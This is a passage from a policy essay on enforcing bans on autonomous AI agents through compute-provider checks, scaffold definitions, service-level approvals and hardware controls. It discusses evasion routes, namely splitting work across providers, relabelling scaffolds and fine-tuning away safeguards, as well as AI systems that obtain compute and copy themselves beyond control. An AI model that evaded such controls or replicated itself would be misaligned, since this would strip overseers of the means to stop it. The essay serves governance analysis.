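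Most of these checks establish who the customer is and how much computation it uses. That suits export control, where the customer's nationality matters, but a well-known domestic company can also build a banned agent. To enforce a ban on agents, a provider would need to know whether the system works without human direction and what range of tasks it performs.

A company that hosts a model can see some warning signs, while one that only rents out chips sees much less. For example, requests may arrive all night, each based on the last answer, as the model uses tools to spend money or open accounts. Ordinary automation can produce the same signs, and Ansari points out that checks on model use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

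Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms when few accounts run banned agents. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool it. Suppose similar software checked 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of which ran banned agents, and misclassified about 5% of each group. It would correctly flag about 950 accounts and wrongly flag about 4,950, so about 84% of its alarms would be false.

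A flag should therefore lead to a question rather than automatic refusal, as a red flag does for an American exporter. Officials could also test common combinations of models and scaffolds and tell providers which ones fall under the ban, as export officials notify exporters about suspect buyers.

Customers can still split their work between providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers share information to detect this. Sharing would work better against training than against agents, because a thousand agents on separate tasks can run at ten companies without any connection between them. Sharing would also reveal details about each provider's customers to its competitors or to a central body.

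### Scaffolding as a class of software

Regulators could control fentanyl-related drugs as a class because chemists could describe the structure they share. A similar description of scaffolding might cover any software that feeds a model's output back to it, lets that output trigger actions elsewhere, and continues without a person's approval.

That definition covers agents, but also a customer service program that reads an email, checks an order, issues a refund and remembers the exchange. Adding "for a broad range of tasks" would exempt the refund program, but the breadth usually comes from the model, and the same loop can run a narrow model or a general one. Removing any of the three features from the definition would make it cover even more ordinary software.

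A definition based on purpose would avoid some of this, but programmers could get around it by describing a general scaffold as a tool for testing websites. Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before directly regulating the people who modify models or build software around them. That order makes sense because far fewer developers build leading models than write scaffolds.

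Rules could instead apply at the services an agent uses. Many platforms already decide which tools an agent may use and keep its programs in a closed test environment. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but controls outside the model can survive. A payment company could require a person's approval before a program opens an account. This rule would not need a definition of scaffolding, but it would protect only the services that adopted it.

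### The case for transfer

The best argument for borrowing these techniques is that running AI at scale needs scarce hardware, most of it in relatively few data centres. Someone with a capable model and ten Nvidia H100 chips could run about 50 copies at full speed, by the rule of thumb used for the thousand agents. Half a million copies would need 100,000 chips. Controlling chips would therefore limit the size of an illegal operation even after controls on the weights had failed.

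It would also leave most users with little reason to break the law. Convenience matters here, as it does with gun kits, and a business that wants reliable service will usually rent it from a large provider, which can check customers and withdraw a dangerous product.

The main reply is that some harm needs very little hardware. Puri estimated the computation needed for several kinds of online fraud and disinformation campaign. Ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips would exceed the highest estimate and cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Puri assumed that small models could do the work well enough, which is not fully proven. These campaigns are also much narrower than a general agent's work. The estimate therefore doesn't refute the argument about large fleets, but it shows that chip controls offer little protection against small-scale misuse.

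The hardware advantage will also shrink if smaller models keep improving. Barnett warns that controls on computation would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

### The case against transfer

Opponents can point out that every part except the chips is software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run those models elsewhere. The parts are also general-purpose, so strict rules would burden millions of lawful users.

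A partial reply is that a copied model still needs a machine to run on, and that licensing and customer checks can concentrate on the largest operators. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, argues that restricting open-weight models without governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. This is a reason to combine controls, but it does not show that controls on hosts are useless. The objection still largely holds for a small group with its own chips and a published model.

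A more serious objection is that a ban on a catastrophic AI system might have to work every time, because one successful evasion may be enough to cause disaster. None of the firearm, drug or export controls has come close to working every time. A gun law can save lives even if thousands of people evade it, because each illegal gun does limited harm.

If the harm grows with the number of agents, a rule that keeps most illegal operations small is worth having even though some will evade it. Evasion is a much stronger objection when a system can obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without help. Barnett notes that some such systems might spread widely and do little damage. But stopping a dangerous one could be extremely difficult, and even shutting down the global internet, an extreme measure that a RAND report considered, might not be enough.

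For such systems, Barnett proposes that governments move all large clusters into monitored data centres before training begins and let rival states verify that they have done so. Barnett's precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to inspect than software, but the clusters that train the largest models are physical too. The precedent is much less useful once a country has the weights, which it can easily hide.
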